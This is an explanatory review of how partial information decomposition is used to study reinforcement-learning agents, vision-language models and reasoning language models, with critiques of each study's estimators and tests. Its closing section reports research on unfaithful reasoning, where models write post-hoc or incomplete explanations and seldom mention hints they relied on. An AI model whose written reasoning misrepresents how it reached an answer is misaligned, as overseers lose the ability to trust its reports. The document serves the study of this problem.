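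In *Quantifying Reinforcement-Learning Agent's Autonomy, Reliance on Memory and Internalisation of the Environment* (2022), Ingel, Makkeh and colleagues tried to measure this choice in reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Their target is the agent's next internal state, M′, and their sources are its present internal state, M, and the state of the environment, E.

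### Two measures of autonomy

Nils Bertschinger, Eckehard Olbrich, Nihat Ay and Jürgen Jost had already used these variables in *Autonomy* (2008) to measure how far an agent determines its own next state. If the environment drives the agent, some of the continuity in the agent's states may only reflect continuity in its surroundings. They therefore condition on the environment, and Ingel and colleagues use the version that conditions on its current state alone:

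A₀ = I(M′; M | E)

If the agent controls the environment, conditioning on E would remove the agent's own influence, so the measure becomes

A* = I(M′; M)

A third quantity, non-trivial informational closure (NTIC), is meant to show how far the agent models its environment. It takes what the environment reveals about the next state on its own and subtracts what it adds for an observer who already knows the present state:

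NTIC = I(M′; E) − I(M′; E | M)

The three equations for two sources split each of these into atoms:

- A₀ = information unique to M + synergy
- A* = information unique to M + redundancy
- NTIC = redundancy − synergy

NTIC is therefore the co-information under another name.

A₀ is ambiguous because it includes synergy. It is 1 bit both for a memory cell that always keeps its bit and for the earlier cell that flips its bit whenever the incoming bit is 1. The whole bit is unique to the memory in the first cell, which fits the idea of a system that governs itself, but it is all synergy in the second. *Autonomy* already acknowledged that in such cases the result can't be attributed to the system or the environment alone. Ingel and colleagues suspect that the unique part is closer to what people mean by autonomy, but they leave the question open.

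### Chasing food on a grid

The first experiment uses a 5 by 5 grid where food appears in the corners. The agent gets +10 for reaching the food and −1 for each move. At every step before the agent arrives, the food disappears with probability 0.04 in one version and 0.1 in the other.

This difference changes the best strategy. Suppose the food is eight moves away and the agent gives up if it vanishes. If the chance of vanishing is 0.04 per step, the food survives eight steps 72% of the time, so the expected reward of 7.2 slightly exceeds the expected penalty of about 7.0. At 0.1, the expected reward is only 4.3, while the expected penalty is 5.7. So the optimal agent always chases the food in the first version, but only goes after nearby food in the second.

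This agent has no memory, so Ingel and colleagues had to define an internal state for it. They first tried its location, but the results were hard to interpret, so they used the set of corners it might be heading for instead. The environment's state is the location of the food, if there is any. They trained the agent with policy iteration, which is guaranteed to find the best strategy, and calculated all the probabilities exactly.

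During training, redundancy and NTIC rose and were almost equal, so there was little synergy. The rise probably means that the agent's destination came to match the food's location, though with a different definition of the internal state it might have meant that the agent had built a model of its environment. The autonomy measures fell towards the end of training. In the version with longer-lasting food, the information unique to the agent's state ended at zero, so the best agent had no autonomy by this measure. This is expected if the food alone determines where the agent goes.

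### A pattern that is sometimes hidden

The second experiment gives the agent a real memory. The environment repeats the symbols 2, 1, 1, and the agent earns 1 for matching the current symbol and loses 0.9 for a mismatch. The environment hides each pass through the pattern with probability h. During a hidden pass, the agent observes 0 at all three steps. An agent can match two thirds of the symbols by always choosing 1, but matching all of them requires keeping track of the pattern during hidden passes.

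The agent is a neural network with a 32-unit LSTM, a standard type of trainable memory. Ingel and colleagues trained 30 agents from different random starting points for each of 11 values of h, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They paused training every 100 steps to record each agent's behaviour and decompose it with the BROJA measure. The shared exclusions measure gave qualitatively similar results.

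In an example run with h = 0.9, success rose from about two thirds to nearly 1, and redundancy rose with it, while synergy stayed close to zero. Across all runs, the correlation between redundancy and success was stronger when the pattern was hidden more often. This makes sense because an agent that cannot see the pattern does well only if its memory matches the state of the environment.

At the end of training, the information unique to memory was a small part of the total for h up to 0.5 and the dominant part above that. Its share rose almost steadily with h, but its amount in bits fell because the total fell proportionally faster than the share rose.

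Ingel and colleagues then tested whether this unique information predicts how well an agent copes with bad observations. They replaced each visible symbol with the wrong one 20% of the time. Agents with more unique information from memory tended to do better under this noise, and the correlation was stronger for higher h.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only visible symbols can be wrong, so noise affects 20% of steps at h = 0, 2% at h = 0.9 and none at h = 1. The correlation was therefore stronger where there was less noise, and when h is near 1 the test measures little more than how well the agent performs without noise. The data also pool all stages of training, so some of the correlation may arise because both quantities change as an agent learns. A better test would compare agents that perform equally well without noise.

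In the other test, the pattern changed to 2, 2, 2. Most agents copied the new pattern when they could see it and played the old one when they could not. Ingel and colleagues report no interesting relation between this behaviour and the agents' atoms. But the behaviour directly shows how these agents combine their inputs, since they act on what they see if they see anything and on memory otherwise.

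### Where a perfect memory appears

Three simple agents show a more basic problem with the unique information from memory. The copier stores only its latest observation and plays 1 when it sees nothing. The holder stores and plays the last symbol it saw. The clock ignores its observations and counts its position in the pattern, starting from the right place. The table gives their BROJA values in bits when the environment hides half of all passes.

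| Agent | Success | Unique to memory | Unique to environment | Redundancy | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copier | 83% | 0 | 0.825 | 0.634 | 0 |
| Holder | 83% | 0 | 0.602 | 0.048 | 0 |
| Clock | 100% | 0 | 0 | 1.585 | 0 |

The clock relies completely on its memory, yet none of the information is unique to its memory. E is the true state of the environment, which includes the position in the pattern even when the agent cannot see it, so an observer who knows E can already work out what the clock will do next. Perfect internalisation therefore appears as redundancy, which fits the finding that redundancy tracked success when the pattern was mostly hidden.

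If the second source is instead what the agent observes, the clock has 1.126 bits of unique information from memory and the copier still has none. Albantakis (2021) made this substitution in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, using evolved agents' sensors in place of the environment when she implemented A₀. She also distinguishes measures based on observed activity from causal ones, which require setting the system to each of its possible states. The equivalent for the LSTM agent would be to overwrite its memory mid-episode and watch what it does.

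In the trained agents, the unique information must come from details of the memory that the current state of the environment does not determine, such as traces of whether earlier passes were visible. These details count even if the agent never acts on them, because the target is its next internal state, not its action. For the same reason, the copier and the holder have different atoms even though they play the same symbols. (A visible pass ends with 1, so the holder also plays 1 throughout a hidden pass.) In *Memory Lens*, Dann, Hofmann and Nowozin (2016) avoided this by measuring the mutual information between an agent's history and its current action. That gives a lower bound on how much memory the behaviour requires, but it does not separate memory from observation as a decomposition can.

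### Six hundred samples for 1,350 cells

The grid experiment used exact probabilities, but Ingel and colleagues had to estimate them for the hidden pattern. They divided the range of memory values into 15 bins of equal width, though they do not explain how they reduced 32 memory units to one value. They then counted how often each combination of present memory, next memory and environment state occurred in 20 episodes of 30 steps, or 600 steps in all. With six environment states, there are up to 15 × 15 × 6 = 1,350 combinations.

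Binning loses information. Two memory values in the same bin may lead to different behaviour, and extreme values can stretch the range so far that most other values fall into a few bins. The small number of samples has the opposite effect and adds spurious information to the estimate.

To see why, suppose an agent ignores two binary inputs and chooses its action by tossing a fair coin, so all its atoms are zero. A researcher observes it four times, once with each combination of inputs. If the researcher treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities, nearly all of the 16 equally likely sequences of actions make the action appear to depend on the inputs.

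| What the four actions look like | Sequences | Redundancy | Unique to first | Unique to second | Synergy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always the same action | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One action differs from the rest, as in the lock | 8 | 0.311 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Action depends on the first input | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action depends on the second input | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
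| Average | | 0.156 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.375 |

On average, the researcher estimates 0.781 bits of information when the true amount is zero, and almost half of that estimate is synergy. Estimates of information cannot be negative, so chance patterns raise their average above zero.

Sampling bias also affects synergy most in real data. Lorenz, Engel and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions*, explain that synergy depends on the full table of both sources and the target, which has many more cells than the table for one source and the target. In the hidden-pattern experiment, 600 steps are spread over 225 cells for memory alone, 90 for the environment alone and 1,350 for both together. If each source has R values and the target has S, the bias with N samples grows roughly as S × R²/N for synergy and at most as S × R/N for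 redundancy.

They tested two corrections. The first recalculates the atoms from half and a quarter of the data, fits a curve to the values against sample size, and extrapolates to an infinite sample. The second shuffles the data to break the link between sources and target, recalculates the atoms, and subtracts the result from the original values. For the coin-tossing agent, shuffling removes the false synergy on average, but not in every dataset. If the four actions happen to look like XOR, only a third of the possible shuffles do too, so the correction subtracts ⅓ of a bit and leaves ⅔ of a bit of false synergy.

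The first correction tends to leave estimates slightly too high and the second slightly too low, so Lorenz and colleagues recommend a weighted combination of the two. In their simulations with 512 samples, corrected estimates were accurate for up to six bins per variable, while uncorrected estimates were accurate for only two. As a rule of thumb, the corrections work well with more than four samples per cell of the full table. For 1,350 cells, that threshold is 5,400 samples, nine times as many as Ingel and colleagues had at each checkpoint.

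Even so, their numbers may not be badly wrong. A trained agent may visit only a small part of the table, and bias depends on the combinations that can actually occur. They also found almost no synergy, the atom that too few samples should inflate most. However, successive steps in an episode depend on each other, so 600 steps provide less information than 600 independent samples, and the bias also affects unique information.

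A reviewer warned about such estimates. Ingel and colleagues replied in the published review record that the estimates are known to converge if the number of bins is fixed, and that they defined the agent's state as the binned memory. Both points are correct, but convergence with unlimited data does not show how large the error is with 600 steps.

### Comparing agents with different totals

More data would not solve a separate problem with the rising share of unique information. The total information differed between values of h, and dividing each atom by the total does not make agents comparable.

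In *Null models for comparing information decomposition across complex systems*, Liardi, Rosas and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with a target that is the average of two correlated Gaussian sources plus noise. They measure redundancy as the smaller of the amounts of information that each source alone provides about the target. When the noise variance is 1, the two sources together provide 2 bits, of which 56% is synergy. Raising the variance to 100 reduces the total to 0.101 bits and the share of synergy to 26%. The added noise makes the system appear to switch from mostly synergy to mostly redundancy, even though the target still combines the sources in the same way.

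The proposed remedy is to compare each system with random systems that have the same total information. A researcher generates many random systems, adjusts the noise in each until its total matches, and decomposes them all. The original system can then be ranked against them, for example as having more unique information than 90% of them. For the hidden-pattern agents, this would test whether the share of unique information at high h is larger than one would expect from the lower total alone. The rank depends on how the researcher generates the random systems, and it doesn't show how many bits an agent takes from its memory.

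### Larger agents

Later researchers have studied harder tasks, mostly by asking a simpler question. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* covers six environments, from balancing a pendulum to surviving in Crafter, a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Federico Pigozzi and Michael Levin trained agents with and without memory, using two kinds of learning algorithm for each environment, and recorded 64 internal units over 50,400 test episodes. They measured causal emergence, the information that the units together provide about their own future and that no part provides alone. Causal emergence early in training predicted the final reward better than a set of standard measures, such as entropy, did.

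To make this feasible, Pigozzi and Levin split the 64 units into two groups, averaged the activity within each and calculated information from correlations, treating the data as Gaussian. This needs far fewer samples than estimating probabilities by counting, but it would give zero for an XOR rule, whose variables are pairwise uncorrelated. The analysis also does not include the environment as a source. An agent that only reacts to slowly changing surroundings also has a predictable internal state, so causal emergence does not show whether an agent relies on memory or observation.

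Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, studied agents in a simulated three-dimensional arena, where the types of barrier around the agent indicated whether the reward was in front of it or behind. Some of the tasks were XOR rules, so the agent had to combine what it detected on different sides. Across their experiments, synergy increased as networks learned several tasks. In small networks that learned logic rules, removing the neurons with the most synergy harmed performance more than removing those with the least, especially for XOR. They did not run this test on the arena agents.

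Monitoring an agent after training may not require a decomposition. Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, track a single ratio that measures how predictable the agent and its environment are from each other. In tests on trained agents that control simulated movement, tracking this ratio detected 89.3% of cases in which the interaction had degraded, while monitoring the reward detected 44.0%. The ratio uses only the exchange between agent and environment, so it can reveal a fault but cannot trace it to the agent's memory.

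## Vision-language models: image, text or both

A vision-language model takes an image and text as input and answers in text. When asked the colour of a banana in a photo, it can use the photo or its learned knowledge that bananas are usually yellow, and a correct answer doesn't show which it used. The same problem arose with the agents that could act on either memory or observation. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) decomposes the answers of 26 models to measure how much they depend on the image, the text or the two together.

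### From a picture and a question to four atoms

All the questions are multiple choice, so the target is which of the few options the model picks. The sources are the picture and the text, which contains the question and the options. The model turns each source into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent patches of the picture or pieces of words. Xiu and colleagues average the image embeddings into one vector and the text embeddings into another.

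They then run the model on each question once normally, once with random noise in place of the picture's embeddings, and once with noise in place of the text's. The noise has the same mean and spread in every dimension as the real embeddings across the dataset, so it removes the content but keeps the numbers in their usual range. Each run gives a probability for every option. If the options' combined score is below 0.3, the method treats the run as a uniform guess. The method doesn't use the correct answers, so the atoms describe what an answer depends on, whether it is right or wrong.

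### How the estimator works

BROJA searches over all distributions with the same two source-target tables. Nobody can write those tables down here, because the sources are long vectors that rarely repeat. Xiu and colleagues therefore use BATCH, an estimator that Liang, Cheng and colleagues developed in *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) to compare datasets and models that combine inputs such as video, sound and text.

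BATCH takes 256 questions at a time and builds a table with a cell for every combination of picture, text and answer, including pictures and texts that never occurred together. One small neural network produces a vector for each pair of picture and answer, and another does the same for each pair of text and answer. The value in a cell is the exponential of the dot product of the two vectors. The Sinkhorn algorithm then repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until the table matches the answer probabilities for each picture alone and each text alone, which makes it one of the distributions that BROJA allows.

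Training adjusts the networks to reduce the information that picture and text together carry about the answer in this table. The lowest value reached estimates the least information compatible with the two single-source relations. Synergy is the model's real information minus this minimum, and the equations give the other atoms.

Liang and colleagues found that BATCH gave the correct values for AND, OR and XOR but did worse on artificial data with many dimensions. When the label depended only on the combination of two sources, BATCH found 0.15 bits of synergy instead of 0.56, and 0.11 bits of redundancy instead of none. It still ranked synergy first, so its rankings seem more trustworthy than its amounts. In *Partial Information Decomposition via Normalizing Flows in Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2025), Zhao, Balachandran and colleagues, including Liang, say that existing methods need a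 lot of computation and are inaccurate for such data. They propose converting the data to a nearly Gaussian form first, which makes the search much easier.

When Liang and colleagues used BATCH, they trained a separate classifier on each source to find out what it reveals about the target. Xiu and colleagues instead used the model's own answers in the noise runs.

### What the 26 models did

The models have between 0.5 and 90 billion parameters and come from 11 families. All are openly available, since the method needs access to a model's embeddings. The table gives rank correlations across the models for the four datasets.

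| Dataset | What it tests | Synergy and accuracy | Co-information and accuracy | Synergy and accuracy lost without the image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMBench | General visual reasoning | 0.75 | −0.76 | 0.81 |
| POPE | Whether an object is in the picture | 0.74 | −0.70 | 0.74 |
| Reefknot | Relations between objects | 0.36 | −0.35 | 0.46 |
| PMC-VQA | Medical images | 0.43 | −0.59 | 0.40 |

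Xiu and colleagues conclude that success on MMBench and POPE depends on combining image and text, while Reefknot and PMC-VQA depend more on what the model knows from language. The correlation between accuracy and information unique to the text was 0.19 on MMBench, about zero on POPE, 0.31 on Reefknot and 0.41 on PMC-VQA. With 26 models, the Reefknot correlations between accuracy and either synergy or text-unique information could be due to chance.

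The InternVL and Qwen-VL families consistently had relatively high synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian had more information unique to the text. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, found the same contrast in 20 models on six benchmarks. Accuracy alone can hide this difference. In their MMBench results, Qwen2.5-VL 7B scored 85.4% and Gemma 3 12B scored 82.5%. But Qwen had 1.10 bits of synergy and 0.63 bits unique to the text, while Gemma had 0.19 bits of synergy and 1.75 bits unique to the text. Without the images, Qwen fell to 74.2% and Gemma only to 81.0%.

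Model size had a less consistent effect. When InternVL2.5 grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters, its accuracy on MMBench and POPE rose by 7.3 points and its share of synergy by 36.8 points. But when Qwen2.5-VL grew from 3 to 7 billion parameters, its accuracy rose by 1.3 points while its share of synergy fell by 6.3 points.

Xiu and colleagues used the logit lens, which decodes each intermediate layer as if it were the last, to find where synergy arises in a model. Little information about the answer appeared in the early layers. Synergy emerged in the middle-to-late layers, often weakened, and then rose sharply at the final layer. Text-unique information peaked just before the end and then dropped. This pattern comes from only a few models. The lens gave no meaningful intermediate answers for two of the six they tried, and in a third, InternVL3 2B, text-unique information did not drop at the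 end.

They also repeated the training of LLaVA-1.5 at two sizes. The first stage trains only the component that translates image embeddings into a form the language model can use. The second, called visual instruction tuning, also trains the language model, using questions and answers about pictures. Synergy stayed close to zero during the first stage and rose during the second. The 7-billion-parameter model gained more synergy, and the 13-billion-parameter model gained more text-unique information.

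Part of the rise in the second stage could come from the model learning the answer format, rather than learning to combine picture and text. Text-unique information was also close to zero in the first stage, even though the language model had already learned a great deal from text. One possible explanation is that the model did not yet answer in the required format, in which case the method would treat its answers as uniform guesses and set every atom to zero.

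### A picture without a question

In the run that replaces the text with noise, the model loses the question as well as the options, so it can't work out which option to choose from the image alone. In an example from Xiu and colleagues, all four models gave each option a probability of 25% in this run.

The image alone therefore carries almost no information about the answer. This small amount is the sum of redundancy and image-unique information, so both must be close to zero in any decomposition without negative atoms. The information the text alone provides then counts as unique to the text, and the rest counts as synergy. Fang and colleagues found less than 0.03 bits of image-unique information for every model and benchmark, and less than 0.02 bits of redundancy on the benchmarks with four options.

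The search over alternative distributions can thus change the result only a little. This explains why plain co-information, which needs no disputed definition, tracks accuracy about as well as synergy on three of the datasets and better on PMC-VQA. It also means that the test format produces much of the synergy. A model that reads the picture perfectly, and uses the text only to identify the question and the letter to choose, would get nearly all its information from synergy. Xiu and colleagues call high synergy "fusion", but this kind of fusion may require only understanding the question.

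The vanishing image-only information probably also explains why averaging the embeddings seems harmless, even though it discards order. "Is the dog left of the cat?" and "Is the cat left of the dog?" contain the same words, so their word embeddings have the same average, and so do two lists with the same options in a different order. Yet when Xiu and colleagues used the last embedding or the largest value in each dimension instead, the synergy of Qwen2.5-VL 7B on MMBench stayed at 1.112 bits, and the other models they tested changed by less than 0.01. The model always receives the full picture and text, and the averages are used only in the estimator's search. If the three runs almost fix the atoms, a poor summary of the sources can change the estimates very little. The stability is therefore weak evidence that averages would be good enough where redundancy and image-unique information are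 large.

### What the model does without the picture

Replacing the picture with noise creates a more serious problem. Suppose each question shows one of four US states, chosen at random, on a map and lists the four names in random order. The model always answers correctly when it can see the map and always picks Vermont when the map is replaced with noise.

Someone who sees only the text cannot predict the model's normal answers, because the map could show any of the four states. Seeing only the map isn't enough either, because the names are in random order. The two together determine the answer, so all 2 bits are synergy. But in the noise run the model confidently picks the letter next to "Vermont". The method counts this as 2 bits of information from the text alone and finds no synergy, so a model that always follows the map looks like one that ignores it.

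The noise run shows what the model would do without the picture, but a decomposition depends on what the text reveals about the answers the model gives with the picture. These can differ when the model has a strong default answer that the picture overrides. Liang and colleagues' original method, which trains a classifier to predict the model's normal answers from the text, would avoid the problem in this example because the text doesn't help predict those answers.

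Something similar may have happened in an example from Xiu and colleagues, in which Gemma 3 had to name a state on a map. The correct answer was Massachusetts. The model favoured Vermont without the image and answered correctly with it, and the method gave high text-unique information and no synergy. Xiu and colleagues interpret this as a second strategy, in which the image corrects a mistaken expectation without combining with the text. But if the image alone gives no information about the answer and still changes it once the text is present, that effect is on average synergy by definition. The missing synergy could come from the noise run rather than from the model.

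The contrast between families may still be real. If Gemma 3 often used images to correct its defaults, it would get many more questions wrong without them. In Fang and colleagues' results, the three Gemma 3 models lost no more than 1.5 points on MMBench when the images were removed.

### How much the image-removal test confirms

In 2023, Liang and colleagues compared atoms with the effect of a missing input. The accuracy a model lost when an input was missing correlated at 0.8 with the information unique to that input. Where the unique information was very small, the loss correlated at 0.73 with synergy. Xiu and colleagues found correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 between synergy and the loss from removing the image, which fits this pattern.

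But synergy in their study is close to a measure of how much the answer probabilities change when noise replaces the picture. The image-removal test measures how many correct answers the model loses when the picture is removed. One would expect these to be related, so the test mainly shows that noise and removal have similar effects. It provides little evidence about whether the decomposition has separated synergy from other kinds of information.

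The agreement also has exceptions. On POPE, Fang and colleagues report nearly the same synergy for Gemma 3 12B (0.53 bits) and Qwen2.5-VL 3B (0.54 bits), but removing the pictures lowered Gemma's accuracy by 1.6 points and Qwen's by 10.7. The four atoms should also add up to at most 1 bit on POPE, because the answers are yes or no, but they exceed that for 16 of the 20 models and reach 1.38 bits for Gemma 3 12B. The accuracies without pictures, between 73% and 84%, are also hard to explain, because POPE asks whether an object is in the picture.

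### Keeping the question in every run

Fang and colleagues also studied models that receive video, sound and text, and kept the text in every run. They decomposed the information that video and sound add once the question is known. Video or sound alone can then be enough to answer the question, so the question format no longer makes synergy almost inevitable.

On questions about music videos that were supposed to require both sight and hearing, Qwen2.5-Omni 7B had 1.42 bits unique to the video, 0.65 bits unique to the sound and only 0.32 bits of synergy. These three quantities ranked in the same order in the other two models. Removing the sound reduced Qwen's accuracy from 62% to 58%. In one example, synergy in the late layers fell when the video and sound stayed the same but the question changed from whether the violin was playing the high pitch to which instrument was playing.

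The sizes of the atoms again need caution, and their ranking is more informative. The three atoms for Qwen2.5-Omni add up to 2.39 bits, but the prompts that Fang and colleagues describe have at most four options, which would limit the total to 2 bits.

### From 26 models to one answer

The correlations compare models, so they don't show that any particular answer depends on the image. A model with high average synergy can still answer many questions from the text alone. Models from the same family also resemble each other, so the 26 models provide less evidence than 26 independent ones would.

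Synergy also doesn't guarantee correctness. If the model in the map example always chose the state listed after the correct one (or the first state when the correct one was last), its synergy would still be 2 bits, but its accuracy would be zero.

Some of the correlation may come from the answer format. Xiu and colleagues count an answer as correct only if its first token is the right letter, and some older models, such as InstructBLIP and Fuyu, tend to write sentences instead. A model that gives the permitted options little probability would get low accuracy and, because of the rule about uniform guesses, low synergy. But the format can't be the whole explanation, because the rule would also lower the total information, which barely correlates with accuracy on POPE.

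Fang and colleagues skip the final averaging step to get values for individual questions, but they state that these values are "not axiomatic pointwise PID atoms". The values also depend on which other questions are in the batch. Yang and colleagues describe measuring such interactions for individual examples as an open issue.

The values can still be useful for ranking questions. Fang and colleagues gave more weight in training to questions where the model seemed to combine picture and text too little, and less to those it seemed to answer from the text. Qwen2.5-VL 7B trained this way reached 64.3% accuracy on another benchmark, MMStar, compared with 62.0% after ordinary training on the same questions. The same weighting lowered Gemma 3 12B's accuracy from 56.2% to 54.3%.

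The runs themselves explain a single answer better than the reported atoms do. In the Massachusetts example, they show that Gemma 3 would have said Vermont without the picture. Repeating the question with other real maps would show whether the answer changes to match the map.

### Attention heads and hallucination

In *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of hallucinations, such as captions that mention objects not in the picture. They examined the models' attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the input. The target is the head's output instead of the model's answer.

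For every head, Qin and colleagues compared the normal output with the output when noise replaced the picture, the text or both. They measured the picture's contribution as how much closer to normal the output is with the picture alone than with neither input, and calculated the text's contribution in the same way. They then subtracted both contributions from the difference between the normal output and the output with neither input. They state that the remainder is "not the true synergy measure". If these differences behave like mutual information, the remainder approximates synergy minus redundancy, so the two can cancel, as they do in co-information.

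Qin and colleagues use the title's term "synergy heads" for heads in which image and text both contribute and neither dominates, so the label does not depend on this remainder. "Mixed heads" would be a more accurate name, because a head that received the same information from both would qualify, although that information would be redundant.

In these heads, the picture contributed 0.43 and the text 0.54 when the model produced correct words, compared with 0.28 and 0.62 when it hallucinated. The contributions shifted in the same direction when Qin and colleagues replaced picture or text tokens with tokens from another example instead of noise, and about 95% of the heads kept their labels. Xiu and colleagues could test their own results with the same kind of replacement.

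Qin and colleagues then rescaled the two contributions in the mixed heads to a fixed balance as the model generated text. When the two contributions were equal, the proportion of LLaVA-1.5 7B's captions that contained invented objects fell from 51.0% to 36.9%. This is good evidence that changing these heads affects hallucination.

It is weaker evidence for their explanation that the model hallucinates when the picture's share falls too low. The contributions during hallucination correspond to a picture share of about 31%. Yet fixing the share at 30% also reduced the proportion of faulty captions, to 39.0%, and every setting they tried between 30% and 70% gave a similar result, so most of the improvement did not depend on giving the picture a larger share. The share mattered more on LLaVA-Bench, a more general test, where the model scored 72.5 without the intervention, 72.1 with a picture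 share of 30% and 75.2 with 60%.

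## Language models: reasoning steps and attention heads

Researchers have applied partial information decomposition to language models in two ways. One group treats the reasoning steps that a model writes before it answers as the sources and the final answer as the target. Others treat attention heads inside the model as the sources and the activity of the same heads one token later as the target. A token is a word or part of a word.

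### Finding repetition in written reasoning

Models trained to reason in writing often repeat themselves. Halder, Zhang and Dutta (2026), in *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, try to detect this automatically. Their method, SLIDER, moves through the text one step at a time. At each position the two sources are the current step and all the text before it, and BROJA supplies the atoms. A repetitive step should have mostly redundant information, so they define a repetition index:

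RRI = R − η × max(U, S)

Here R is the redundancy, U the information unique to the current step, S the synergy, and η a weight of at least 1. A step counts as repetitive if its index is above zero.

A decomposition needs many samples, but a model's solution to one problem provides only one. Halder and colleagues therefore had another model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite each problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. A small text encoder turned the earlier text, the current step and the answer into embeddings, and a clustering algorithm sorted each of these three sets of embeddings into 10 groups. They then calculated the atoms from how often the groups occurred together.

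One of their examples asks how many hours James runs in a week if he runs 664 miles a day, five days a week, at 10 miles an hour. They made 1,000 variants of this problem by filling in the numbers directly. The model QwQ-32B wrote six steps. The table gives the reported atoms for the last three steps and the index calculated from them with η = 1.25, the value used for this model.

| Step | Redundancy | Unique to the step | Synergy | Index, 10 clusters | Index, 20 clusters |
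| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4: divides 3,320 miles by 10 | 0.362 | 0.710 | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.330 |
| 5: checks the result by another route | 0.628 | 0.382 | 0.152 | 0.151 | −0.008 |
| 6: reviews the problem and restates the answer | 0.785 | 0.490 | 0.071 | 0.173 | 0.200 |

With 10 clusters, the index identifies the steps a reader would probably call repetitive. Halder and colleagues say the overall pattern stays the same with 15 or 20 clusters, and redundancy does remain the largest atom in steps 5 and 6. But with 20 clusters, the index for step 5 falls just below zero, so the step no longer counts as repetitive.

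If we decomposed the exact numbers instead of the clusters, the index would flag step 4, even though it is the one division that the problem requires. Only the daily mileage varies between the variants, and step 1 already states it, so a reader can work out the answer from either step alone. All 9.95 bits about the answer are therefore redundant, and step 4 has no unique information.

This is a general difficulty with applying Shannon's theory to reasoning. The question normally determines the answer, so a correct calculation adds no information, however much work it saves. Step 4 has unique information in the table only because the encoder and the clusters lose detail from the text, so the mileage in step 1 no longer determines the answer. The index detects something closer to the answer becoming easy to read off than to it becoming determined. That may be useful to detect, but it depends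 on the encoder, and the theory behind the atoms does not cover it.

### How well the index works

The best test uses PRMBench, a collection of solutions in which annotators marked redundant steps. The index classified 61.91% of steps correctly, compared with 51.60% for textual similarity and 48.38% for a measure of how much each step reduces the model's uncertainty about the next token. Random guessing would score 50%, so the index's lead of more than 10 points is over two very weak baselines.

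With only 50 variants, the estimates are also rough. Three variables with 10 groups each have 1,000 possible combinations, which would require 4,000 samples under the rule of thumb from Lorenz and colleagues. If the groups were unrelated and equally common, the estimate from 50 samples would average about 2.8 bits of information instead of zero. Related groups occur in fewer combinations, so the error is probably smaller in practice.

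Halder and colleagues then correlate the number of repetitive steps in each solution with its length in tokens. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the rank correlation was 0.91 for QwQ-32B, 0.95 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. On the harder AIME 2025 problems, it was 0.75, 0.89 and 0.82 respectively.

These figures don't show that steps in longer solutions are more likely to be repetitive, because the score is a count and a longer solution has more chances to raise it. If 40% of all steps after the first were repetitive regardless of length, a solution with four steps would score 1.2 on average and one with ten steps would score 3.6. Dividing the score by the number of steps after the first would correct for this. The correlations also don't show how closely length and score are related across individual solutions. They were calculated from averages over groups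 of solutions of similar length, 50 groups for GSM8K and seven for AIME, and averaging removes most of the variation between individual solutions.

The fine-tuning experiment has a similar weakness. For each of 1,000 GSM8K problems, Halder and colleagues had one solution from QwQ and one from the DeepSeek model. They built nine training sets that favoured the more repetitive solution to different degrees, averaging 1.71 to 3.50 repetitive steps, and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each. Less repetitive training data led to shorter solutions (a rank correlation of 0.98 between repetition and length), which a language model rated as more efficient (−0.97 between repetition and efficiency score). Accuracy stayed between 87.4% and 89.5%.

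So selecting data with the index can make a model more concise with little or no loss of accuracy. The decomposition may not be necessary, though. The index rises with length, so choosing the shorter of the two solutions might have worked just as well. Counting tokens is also much faster than running SLIDER, which took about three minutes for each QwQ solution.

A high index also doesn't show that a step was wasted. Step 5 of the running problem is a check by a different method, and it could have caught a mistake. The GSM8K analysis includes only problems that the two reasoning models solved, and in a correct solution a successful check always looks like repetition.

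### Did the model use the step?

Suppose one model works out James's running time internally while reading the question, then writes a plausible explanation. Another model gets each result from the step before. If both write the same text, every decomposition of that text gives the same atoms. This is the same problem as with the duplicate-input agent. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) likewise argues that checking whether written steps are consistent cannot distinguish step-by-step reasoning from explanation after the fact.

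SLIDER's evidence is even less direct, because GPT-4o-mini wrote nearly all the text used in its benchmark estimates. The atoms describe how steps and answers go together in solutions of that form, not in observed attempts by QwQ to solve 50 problems.

An experiment with deliberate errors shows that the information a reasoning step carries about the answer can be a poor measure of whether the model used that step. Halder and colleagues used the task of calculating 3x, 2y and then 3x + 2y, and added random errors to one of the steps while leaving the final answer correct. As errors became more common, the synergy and the information unique to the faulty step fell. Halder and colleagues suggest that this drop could help identify mistakes. But if a model had relied on the faulty step, the error would have carried over into its answer, and the step would still have predicted that answer well.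 A drop in information therefore points to errors that the answer did not depend on, while the most important errors, those that change the answer, would be harder to detect.

To find out whether a model uses a step, we have to change the step. If we replace 3,320 miles with 3,400 in step 2 and let the model continue, an answer of 340 hours would show that it used the number. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) similarly adds small random offsets to the numbers in a step, but asks for the answer immediately. It calls the step "true-thinking" if the answer changes and "decorative" if it hardly does. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) also injects errors, to test whether written reasoning constrains what comes next. It cites evidence that written reasoning can also be incomplete: when reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning relied on a hint, they mentioned it less than 20% of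 the time.

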